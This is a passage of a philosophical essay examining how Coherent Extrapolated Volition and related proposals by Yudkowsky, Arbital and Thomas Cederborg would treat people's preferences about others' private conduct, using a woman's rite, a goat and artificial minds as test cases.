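All of this assumes there is a fact about what each neighbour would think after idealization. The philosopher David Sobel raised several doubts about this in 1994, which crazy88 and a co-author apply to CEV. People's outlooks change as they get older, so idealizing a woman at twenty and at sixty might produce two advisers who disagree. It seems arbitrary to listen to only one, and it isn't clear how to combine their advice.

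In reply, crazy88 and the co-author suggest simulating many versions of the person, starting from different ages and developing in different ways, and letting them vote and trade with one another. They admit that this may not work as a definition of what is good for her, but they think it could still give an AI a reasonable idea of what she values. The vote would produce an answer about the rite, but that answer might depend on which versions had a vote, and they acknowledge that choosing them could require care.

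Sobel also argued that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one may leave a person unable to experience another without bias. To judge the rite fairly, the second neighbour might have to spend years practising it, and by then she might no longer be able to see it as she does now. If she first spent years in a strict congregation, she might never be able to appreciate the rite.

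Sobel's last worry was that an idealized person might find her ordinary self so limited that she would think that self better off dead. He was concerned with how people judge their own lives, but the same thing could happen when they judge other people's. Someone who had experienced every great work of music and mathematics might be appalled by neighbours who contentedly spend their evenings playing cards. If she didn't mind their card games before she was idealized, her contempt would have come from the idealization.

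Murphy (1999) notes that these theorists describe the ideal conditions differently, and the differences can also matter for external preferences. Suppose a man knows everything relevant about the rite and still feels disgusted, though he thinks his disgust is silly and wishes it would go away. By Brandt's test, his wish to see the rite stopped is rational if it survives the therapy. Harsanyi objects to this feature of the test, using the case of a drug addict. If the therapy fails to remove the addict's craving, but the addict judges that he would be better off without it, Harsanyi would go by the addict's judgment. Under CEV, the disgusted man's wish to be different would count against his disgust too.

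Harsanyi admits that the result also depends on who does the idealizing, because anyone who works out another person's informed preferences has to use the best information he has himself. A devout official and an atheist official would idealize the same townsman differently, each correcting the townsman's beliefs about God in a different direction. A superintelligence would know far more than either official, but the townspeople would have to trust it about that too.

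Yudkowsky accepts that there may be no definite answer. He would have the AI estimate the range of possible results and leave options open where people's extrapolated wishes diverge. That is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, and the woman can continue if leaving options open means leaving her alone. But it doesn't protect her if nearly every way of idealizing the townspeople leads them to condemn the rite.

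### Whose moral judgment it uses

According to Velleman, Brandt described his procedure as "value-free reflection". Yudkowsky's third change isn't value-free. Yudkowsky imagines reducing Fred's hatred and keeping his scruples, and a critic may ask why he shouldn't reduce the scruples and keep the hatred instead.

Yudkowsky answers that this is Fred's own choice, because Fred already wants to be free of hatred. Programmers who told the AI to extrapolate compassion and ignore hatred would be relying on their own view of which is better. Yudkowsky also says we can't start by asking what a wiser person would call wise, since we would need a standard of wisdom to find that person. Instead, we can ask what someone would mean by wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, and then ask again from her new point of view.

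This is a good answer to the charge that programmers would be imposing their own morality, but it does less to protect the woman. Some people wish they were less tolerant. A lukewarm believer may be ashamed that the rite doesn't bother him, and may admire his grandfather, who would have driven her out of town. If the AI extrapolated the man he wishes he were, that man might object to the rite, though the believer now doesn't. Yudkowsky doubts that most people have no wish to be nicer, though he admits this is only an intuition. He may be right about most people, but the believer also thinks he would be a better man if the rite bothered him.

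The result of idealization depends heavily on the company people keep while they grow up farther together. The believer might spend those years getting to know the woman, or attending a congregation that denounces her every week. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include social influences that make people nicer, and suggests that it might leave out others, such as trashy television. Arbital likewise proposes separating valid arguments from things that merely change people's minds, such as a rotating pattern on a screen that hacks the viewer's brain, using standards that the people themselves would endorse. Nearly everyone would agree to leave out the pattern, but the believer and the woman would probably disagree about whether to leave out a sermon that moved him to tears.

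## Whether an AI acting on idealized values should count them

If some of the townspeople would still want the rite stopped after idealization, an AI that acts on idealized values needs a rule for handling that wish. Its designers could exclude external preferences from the start, as Dworkin would, and as Harsanyi would in his later work. In 2004, Yudkowsky considered building protections for individuals into CEV and decided against it.

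### Why Yudkowsky wrote no rights into CEV

Yudkowsky explains his decision in a printed exchange with a reader, Christian Rovner, who worries that an extrapolated majority could coerce a minority. Yudkowsky replies that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them. He asks whether, if a small minority believed in some right and Rovner did not, Rovner would want their belief to have power over him. Rovner answers, "Not over me, but over themselves."

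Rovner is asking for a protected domain. Yudkowsky objects that a programmer who built one in would be deciding for all humanity that people may not impose on one another. When Rovner says that libertarianism just means not imposing your will on others, Yudkowsky tells him to go one step further and not impose his libertarianism on humankind. Yudkowsky also says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guesses that whatever system humanity chose to replace CEV would include a bill of rights, but he doesn't think programmers should write it.

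Yudkowsky's other argument is that a collective procedure can vote to let each person's wishes govern her own life, but a system of separate individual wishes can't turn itself into a collective one. If the programmers start with the individual system and get its rules wrong, nobody can correct the mistake. He says he would start with individuals if the switch were possible only in the other direction.

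Yudkowsky's main example of what could go wrong is infants. A six-month-old doesn't want to become an adult human, so an AI that extrapolated only the infant's own volition might turn it into a strange kind of super-infant. The parents would be horrified, but their horror wouldn't count because it would be an external preference. Yudkowsky suspects that 95 percent of people would want to prevent this, though he allows that a later civilization might take the infant's side.

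The argument about correcting mistakes is weaker than it looks, because a collective adopts individual liberty only if it wants to. Yudkowsky himself says that 80 percent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent, who would then have no say in the next round. That would be as hard to undo as a programmer's mistake. He also admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", so programmers who leave out a protected domain are choosing for everyone too.

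Yudkowsky does describe two safeguards. One is a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would see the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. He thinks programmers may be allowed to shut the AI down but not to direct it. A judge might well reject a future full of torture, but would hardly shut down a superintelligence to prevent a ban on one woman's rite.

The other safeguard is that the AI would ask whether each person wants a given desire included in his volition. A townsman who dislikes the rite but thinks the choice is the woman's would exclude his dislike, like Sen's liberal individual, but a zealot would include his.

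### How much agreement a ban would need

In Yudkowsky's account of CEV, the AI acts where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and few people strongly disagree, so a weak, confused preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want the AI to stop a rogue machine from turning them into paperclips, but they would disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should stop the machine and leave the toppings alone.

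Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require more agreement before steering people into a particular future than before preventing one. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

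This rule would make it very hard to force everyone to take up the rite, but it might make the rite easy to ban. Yudkowsky says the AI needs less consensus when people want to avoid a narrower range of futures, and a ban on one unusual practice rules out very little. For example, if our distant selves loathed cheesecake, the AI could take it away from people more easily than it could have given it to them.

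The woman can object too. Her wish to be left alone is strong and clear, and Yudkowsky says it should be easier to counter agreement than to create it. But his rules don't settle whether the rite or the ban requires agreement. A presumption in favour of people's choices in their own domain would settle it, but that is roughly what Rovner wanted.

Yudkowsky also gives a reason to expect hostile preferences to have little effect. He argues that the wishes of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other cancel out, whereas Gandhi loved everyone, so his wishes add to those of other kind people. This is plausible for two large groups that hate each other, but much less reassuring for the woman, because fifty people wish her ill and she would be outnumbered even if she hated them all back.

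In the same paper, Yudkowsky withdrew his proposal to fix these rules about agreement in CEV's starting procedure, because they might make it too hard for humanity to replace a bad first version. He kept them as suggestions for a pleasant future. He also suggested that the AI should choose a few background rules for the world and not manage the details of individual lives. That would probably help the woman more than anything else he proposes, but the extrapolated majority would have to choose it.

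### The fallback for a selfish majority

Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only a fifth of humanity cares about being nice. The rest wouldn't vote to make themselves miserable, but they might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since it wouldn't harm the voters. In 2004 he accepted this risk, because he thought that trying to rule it out in advance might exclude something that made more sense than he realized.

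Arbital later proposed a check in which the AI first extrapolates everyone on Earth, then separately extrapolates the project's contributors and asks only whether they accept the first result. If they reject it as too horrible, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would neither consult other people's volitions nor care about their welfare. The contributors then vote on the second result, and the AI shuts down if they reject that too.

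During each vote, the AI ignores strategic reasons for rejecting a result, such as hoping for a better one in the next round. Arbital defends the exclusion as a kind of poetic justice, since someone who thinks it's fine to act without regard for others can hardly complain about being treated the same way.

The fallback selects people by how they would treat others if they had power over them, not by whether they hold external preferences. Most of the sincere objectors would pass, because they care about the woman's welfare even though they want her to stop. But it would exclude a man who wishes nobody ill and is completely indifferent to other people. The fallback also applies only if the contributors reject the first result, which they probably wouldn't do over one banned rite.

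### Bargaining as if by lottery

Arbital also suggested that extrapolated people could settle their disagreements through a parliamentary model, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. In the version for CEV, each person has a delegate who bargains and votes on her behalf. A delegate who cares strongly about one issue can give way on others in exchange for support on that one.

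According to Arbital, this would probably protect animals. Most people wouldn't gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objected could win by concentrating its influence on that issue. The woman's delegate could likewise use all its influence to keep the rite.

Delegates in the model must bargain as if a lottery will settle the vote, although no lottery takes place. Because even one vote would give an outcome some chance of winning, a delegate with very few votes still has something to trade. Without this rule, a narrow but solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else and would have no reason to bargain.

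In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg showed that this gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others. Suppose 1 percent of people want everyone else to live in hell. Call a good future worth 1 to each of the others, an empty future worth 0, and hell worth −100. If a random delegate ruled, the others could expect

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = 0.99 - 1.00 = -0.01$$

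An empty future would be slightly better for them than the lottery, so their delegates would concede almost everything to the 1 percent in return for a promise not to vote for hell.

More generally, if a fraction $f$ of the population wants a hell that is $k$ times as bad as a good future is good, the others do worse than nothing whenever

$$(1-f) - fk < 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad f > \frac{1}{1+k}$$

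A superintelligence could presumably think of very bad hells. If hell is a million times as bad as a good future is good, about one person in a million is enough to offset the good.

In Cederborg's own version, a tiny number of fanatics believe that heretics deserve the worst possible punishment. They would accept a milder one if it were nearly certain, and the heretics' delegates would agree to it to avoid even a small chance of the worst. The milder punishment can still be terrible. If the worst punishment is worth −1,000,000 to a heretic and the fanatics are 1 percent of the population, the lottery is worth about −9,999 to her, so her delegate would accept a certain punishment worth −9,000. Cederborg imagines that the AI could create vast numbers of minds for each heretic, designed so that she cares about them as much as possible, and then torture them.

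The fanatics in this example aren't bluffing. They sincerely believe that heretics ought to suffer, and their delegates are just representing them well.

A reviewer commenting on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* thought the torture example distracted some readers, and suggested a case about cake and spanking with five people, one of them a sadist. If a spanking is more than four times as bad as the cake is good, the other four would rather give up all the cake and have no spanking than take a one-in-five chance that the sadist decides.

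The household shows how the bargaining differs from adding up welfare. The town has 212 people, including the 50 ill-wishers. Suppose an ill-wisher who ruled would do something to the woman worth −1,000 units to her, she or her friend would let the rite continue, which is worth 50 to her, and everyone else would end it. If the ruler were chosen at random, her expected result would be about −235. A utilitarian adding up everyone's preferences counts each ill-wisher's spite as only 1 unit, because that is how much the ill-wisher minds. In the parliament, the woman would concede a great deal to be rid of that spite, because how much she concedes depends on how much she fears the ill-wisher.

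In a note he added to Arbital's page in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that the objection was more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He also wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, potentially including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV, though he thought unenhanced humans probably shouldn't try it anyway.

One commenter on Cederborg's post doubts that the problem would arise in practice. He guesses that nobody would still be a fanatic after idealization, because people who advocate eternal torture are confused. He also suggests, without much confidence, that fanatics are rare and that redesigned minds might not be capable of suffering that far exceeds their happiness.

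One fanatic in a million may be enough, so their rarity is little comfort. The guess about idealization is more plausible, since belief in hell often depends on factual claims, but that doesn't help with a sadist who is comfortable with his cruelty. Cederborg replies that the procedure always gives the most influence to whoever is most determined to hurt others, whatever population it starts with.

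### Cederborg's rule

Cederborg thinks the fanatics only reveal a deeper problem. In his example, Steve, an ordinary person among billions, has almost no influence over which preferences about him the AI will adopt. He might be lucky if the people around him are kind, but he has no particular reason to expect an AI chosen this way to help him.

Cederborg therefore suggests changing the procedure. The AI would take a preference about Steve into account only if the preference counts as concern for his well-being, or if he would approve of including it. The same rule applies to everyone else. Under this rule, the fanatics can't threaten the heretics, because a wish to see someone in hell isn't concern for her well-being and she wouldn't approve of including it. The heretics then have no reason to concede anything.

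The rule gives the woman more protection than Russell's because it applies to sincere objectors as well as ill-wishers. An objection to what she does at home counts only if it expresses concern for her or she approves of counting it. Her friend's wish that she be free to continue meets both conditions, so the rule counts a generous preference that Dworkin would exclude.

Cederborg's rule also answers part of Yudkowsky's case against starting with individuals. Yudkowsky feared that an AI that looked only at an infant's own volition would ignore everyone who wanted the infant to grow up. The rule lets the parents' wish count, because it is concern for the infant. Yudkowsky could still say that Cederborg is writing a right into the starting procedure, and that a majority might reasonably reject it. Cederborg would agree that this is a choice, since he says that the rule isn't objectively correct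 and that someone intent on making others suffer might have good reason to oppose it. But he claims that almost any human being has reason to refuse an AI without such a rule, because that AI would leave her fate to the preferences of billions of other people.

The rule has two difficulties. The first is that concern for someone's well-being can be oppressive. The missionary wants to ban the rite to save the woman's soul. Because he is concerned for her, his preference counts even though she doesn't want it to. If enough townspeople feel as he does, their preferences outweigh hers. Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy would help, because the missionary's concern could then support only what she would want if she were informed.

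The second difficulty is deciding what a preference is about. A wish that the woman stop is clearly about her. But a townsman may say that he wants there to be no blood rites anywhere, and has never thought about her in particular. If the rule ignores only preferences that name someone, he can get around it by speaking generally. But if it covers every preference whose fulfilment would affect someone, it covers almost everything, including the neighbours' wish for a quiet night. The neighbours would be content with thicker walls, so they can describe what they want without mentioning how anyone else lives, while the townsman can't. This difference may be the best place to draw the line, although Cederborg doesn't draw it there.

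Cederborg now calls the general requirement "Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence", meaning that each person has meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. He regards it as necessary for a safe design but far from sufficient. The rule about Steve is one of many possible versions.

### Other ways of adding up idealized preferences

Other procedures besides the lottery also favour people with a single fierce wish. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) considers an AI that finds a perfect utility function for each person, rescales the functions so that they all have the same variance (how widely a person's utilities are spread across the possible outcomes), and maximizes the sum. Cederborg warns about people with very "spiky" utility functions, even though equalizing variance seems fair because nobody can gain influence by claiming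 to feel everything more strongly.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 possible outcomes and the AI scales everyone's values to have a variance of 1. An ordinary person likes half of the outcomes, which are worth 1 each to him, and dislikes the other half, which are worth −1 each. A fanatic cares only about one outcome, in which the woman suffers horribly, and is indifferent among the rest. To give him the same variance, the AI has to make that outcome worth about 100 more to him than any other. An ordinary person who dislikes it loses only 2 compared with an outcome he likes, so it takes about fifty such people to outweigh one fanatic.

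The woman dreads that outcome more than anyone else does, but she also cares about her health, her friends and many other things, and each takes up some of her variance. The fanatic cares only about that outcome, so all of his variance can go toward hurting her.

Cederborg's rule would remove the fanatic's preference before the rescaling. The AI would then rescale what was left of his utility function, and if he cared about nothing else, nothing would be left to rescale. That doesn't seem unfair to him, because any preferences he had about himself would still count.

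### Beings who cannot object

So far the case against external preferences has concerned a woman who can speak for herself. But sometimes only outsiders object to what happens in someone's home, because the victim can't. Suppose the woman stops going to the butcher and instead keeps a goat in her cellar and bleeds it every week. The goat suffers but has no delegate. Her neighbours' wish that she stop is an external preference about what she does at home, and an AI that ignored all such preferences would let her continue.

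Artificial minds could be in a much worse position. If a man creates minds on his own computer and torments them, no other person has to lose anything. Yudkowsky's selfish majority would let him do it. If the AI excluded external preferences and gave the minds no standing of their own, it would also have to let him, even if everyone else was appalled.

Some preferences of this kind are also among the best that people have. A reader commented on Arbital's page that many people care about what happens in the world, not only about their own lives, and that preferences about the world are the ones that really matter from an altruistic point of view. A woman who has spent her life trying to end factory farming would find it odd if the AI gave her a better house and ignored the farms.

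The natural reply is that the AI should count the victims' interests directly. Like the planner with the playground, it could count the goat's pain without asking how upset the neighbours are. This would also protect the goat better, because if its protection depended on the neighbours' distress, the woman could remove that protection by keeping the cellar secret.

Arbital favors letting people protect animals through their own votes rather than extrapolating the volitions of mammals, for three reasons. First, we might be wrong about how much mammals matter, and if we are right, our own extrapolated volitions will reflect that. Second, extrapolated animals might have very strange wishes, such as becoming emperors over other suffering animals. Third, since not everybody cares about animals, it seems fairer for those who do to use some of their own influence to protect them.

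The second reason counts against giving a goat a vote, but not against taking its pain into account. The AI could do that without asking what a vastly more intelligent goat would want.

The third reason is harder to accept. In the parliament, a vegan's delegate who protects the goat has less influence left for anything else, while the delegates of people who don't care about the goat can demand something in return for their support. That is a reasonable way to share out pizza, but if the goat matters, its safety shouldn't depend on how much somebody else is willing to give up for it. An abolitionist who had to buy each slave's freedom with her own savings would have the same complaint.

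Arbital also notes that animals can't sponsor the project or get angry if it leaves them out. But very young children and uncontacted tribes can't do much about being left out either, and Arbital includes them, partly because ignoring powerless living people would be the act of a jerk. It adds that the children's relatives might take offense. If decency is the reason to include the children, it gives the goat some claim as well.

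But somebody has to decide which beings have interests. Arbital's first reason is strong here, because designers who gave standing to every mammal, or to no computer program, could make a terrible mistake that nobody could correct. Leaving the decision to extrapolated humanity avoids that mistake, but it lets a selfish majority decide that the minds running on its computers feel nothing.

Perhaps the AI could ask people for a judgment without counting their preferences. It would ask each idealized person whether the goat can suffer and whether that suffering matters, and ignore how much the person would mind if it continued. If the answers were yes, the AI would add the goat's own pain to the sum. People who didn't care about goats would have nothing to bargain with, and a thousand people's weak dislike of the woman's cellar couldn't add up to a reason against her.

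Nothing would force the idealized people to answer honestly, though, and a farmer's income may bias his judgment even after years of reflection. The question would also give the townspeople another way to object. If they see victims as readily as the people Gray and colleagues studied, some would say that the rite injures a god, an ancestor or the soul of the town. Idealization should help with such claims, since they concern whether a victim exists. It would help less if people disagreed about what makes something a victim, as they well might about an artificial mind.

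### Four rules compared

The table compares four rules an AI might follow. The first counts everyone's present preferences. The second counts the preferences people would have after idealization. The third excludes hostile preferences and counts the rest, and the fourth is Cederborg's. The cases are a townsman distressed by the rite, an ill-wisher, the mother of a grown man who has joined the rite and fasts for days at a time, and a neighbour who objects to the bleeding of the goat.

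| | Count everything | Count what survives idealization | Exclude hostile preferences | Cederborg's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Townsman's bare-knowledge distress | Counts | Depends on whether his objection survives | Counts | His wish that she stop doesn't count unless she approves |
| Ill-wisher's spite | Counts | Counts if he is content to be spiteful | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Mother's worry | Counts | Counts if it survives the facts | Counts | Counts, even if her son objects |
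| Neighbour's objection to the bleeding | Counts as strongly as people feel it | Counts, even if it would arise only after reflection | Counts | Depends on whether it is about the woman or the goat |
| Edge of the woman's protected domain | Wherever others mind too little to outweigh her | Wherever idealized people would mind too little | As under the first rule, but with malice removed | Around preferences about her, except those that show concern for her or that she accepts |

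The first three rules don't really give the woman a protected domain, since she keeps her freedom only until the objections become strong enough. Idealization makes the limits of that freedom harder for her to know, because she would have to predict what her neighbours would think after years of reflection. She might also lose a freedom that nobody currently objects to.

Only Cederborg's rule lets the woman decide whether an objection counts. But it deals with preferences, and the townsman can say that he is asking only for a good night's sleep, not for anything about her. Dworkin's exclusion had the same gap, and the same repair seems to work. The AI can help him sleep without restricting her.

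The mother's worry is the hardest case for Cederborg's rule. If her son were four, nearly everyone would want her concern to count over his protests. He is thirty, but the rule as worded treats her concern the same way. Fasting may be bad for him, and the AI could reasonably tell him what it knows about the risks. But if he understands them and still wants to fast, counting her concern against him would give him less control over his body than Mill would have allowed him. The AI needs to know whether the son can judge his own good, and his mother's motives don't determine that.

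In the goat case, the outcome depends on whether the AI classifies the neighbour's objection as being about the woman's conduct or about the goat. The rule excludes objections to her conduct, so the goat would go on bleeding. It doesn't exclude objections about the goat, because the goat isn't one of the people whose approval matters. But a townsman could then say that his objection to the original rite is about God, who isn't one of those people either. To admit the neighbour's objection and not the townsman's, the AI has to decide that there is a goat in the cellar with interests of its own. It can then count those interests and no longer needs the neighbour's objection.

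### Whether developers will face this choice

Some people think these rules are unlikely to matter for the first powerful AI systems. In a reply to *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Seth Herd argues that developers will probably build AI that follows instructions, because it is easier to build than AI that acts on humanity's values and because they would rather it serve their own goals than everyone's. A commenter on Cederborg's earlier post similarly argues that governments would accept a bargaining procedure only if it served them better than acting alone.

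Cederborg answers that building an AI that follows instructions would only postpone the choice. Arbital itself expects a more limited AI to come before CEV, and whoever controlled that AI might later use it to build one that acts for everyone. They might also have to hurry if they feared losing power to people with different values. Herd agrees with nearly all of this, but thinks a political pause in AI development is too unlikely to be worth planning for.

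Cederborg also argues that people couldn't just ask the first AI to choose a rule for them, because any answer would already depend on some way of settling disagreements, and people disagree about that too. He seems right that a more intelligent AI wouldn't make the choice neutral, but it could still help people find out what each rule would do. The problem with the lottery went unnoticed for years, even though it takes only one line of arithmetic to show.

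Another commenter, replying to Cederborg's *The case for more alignment target analysis (ATA)* (2024), thinks that alignment targets will plausibly evolve out of documents that AI companies already write, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The commenter who doubted that fanaticism would survive idealization describes Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude as a list of special cases, many of which contradict one another. He doesn't expect that approach to work for a superintelligence.

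Special cases may be less of a defect here than he suggests, since a four-year-old's mother, a thirty-year-old's mother and an ill-wisher probably need different treatment. An assistant that follows instructions can often avoid adding up preferences. If the townsman wants to petition against the rite, the assistant can help him write the petition, and the council can still turn him down. If he asks for help frightening the woman into stopping, the assistant can refuse because of what he wants to do to her, without deciding how much his distress should count. An AI that acted for the whole town would have to decide whether to grant the petition.
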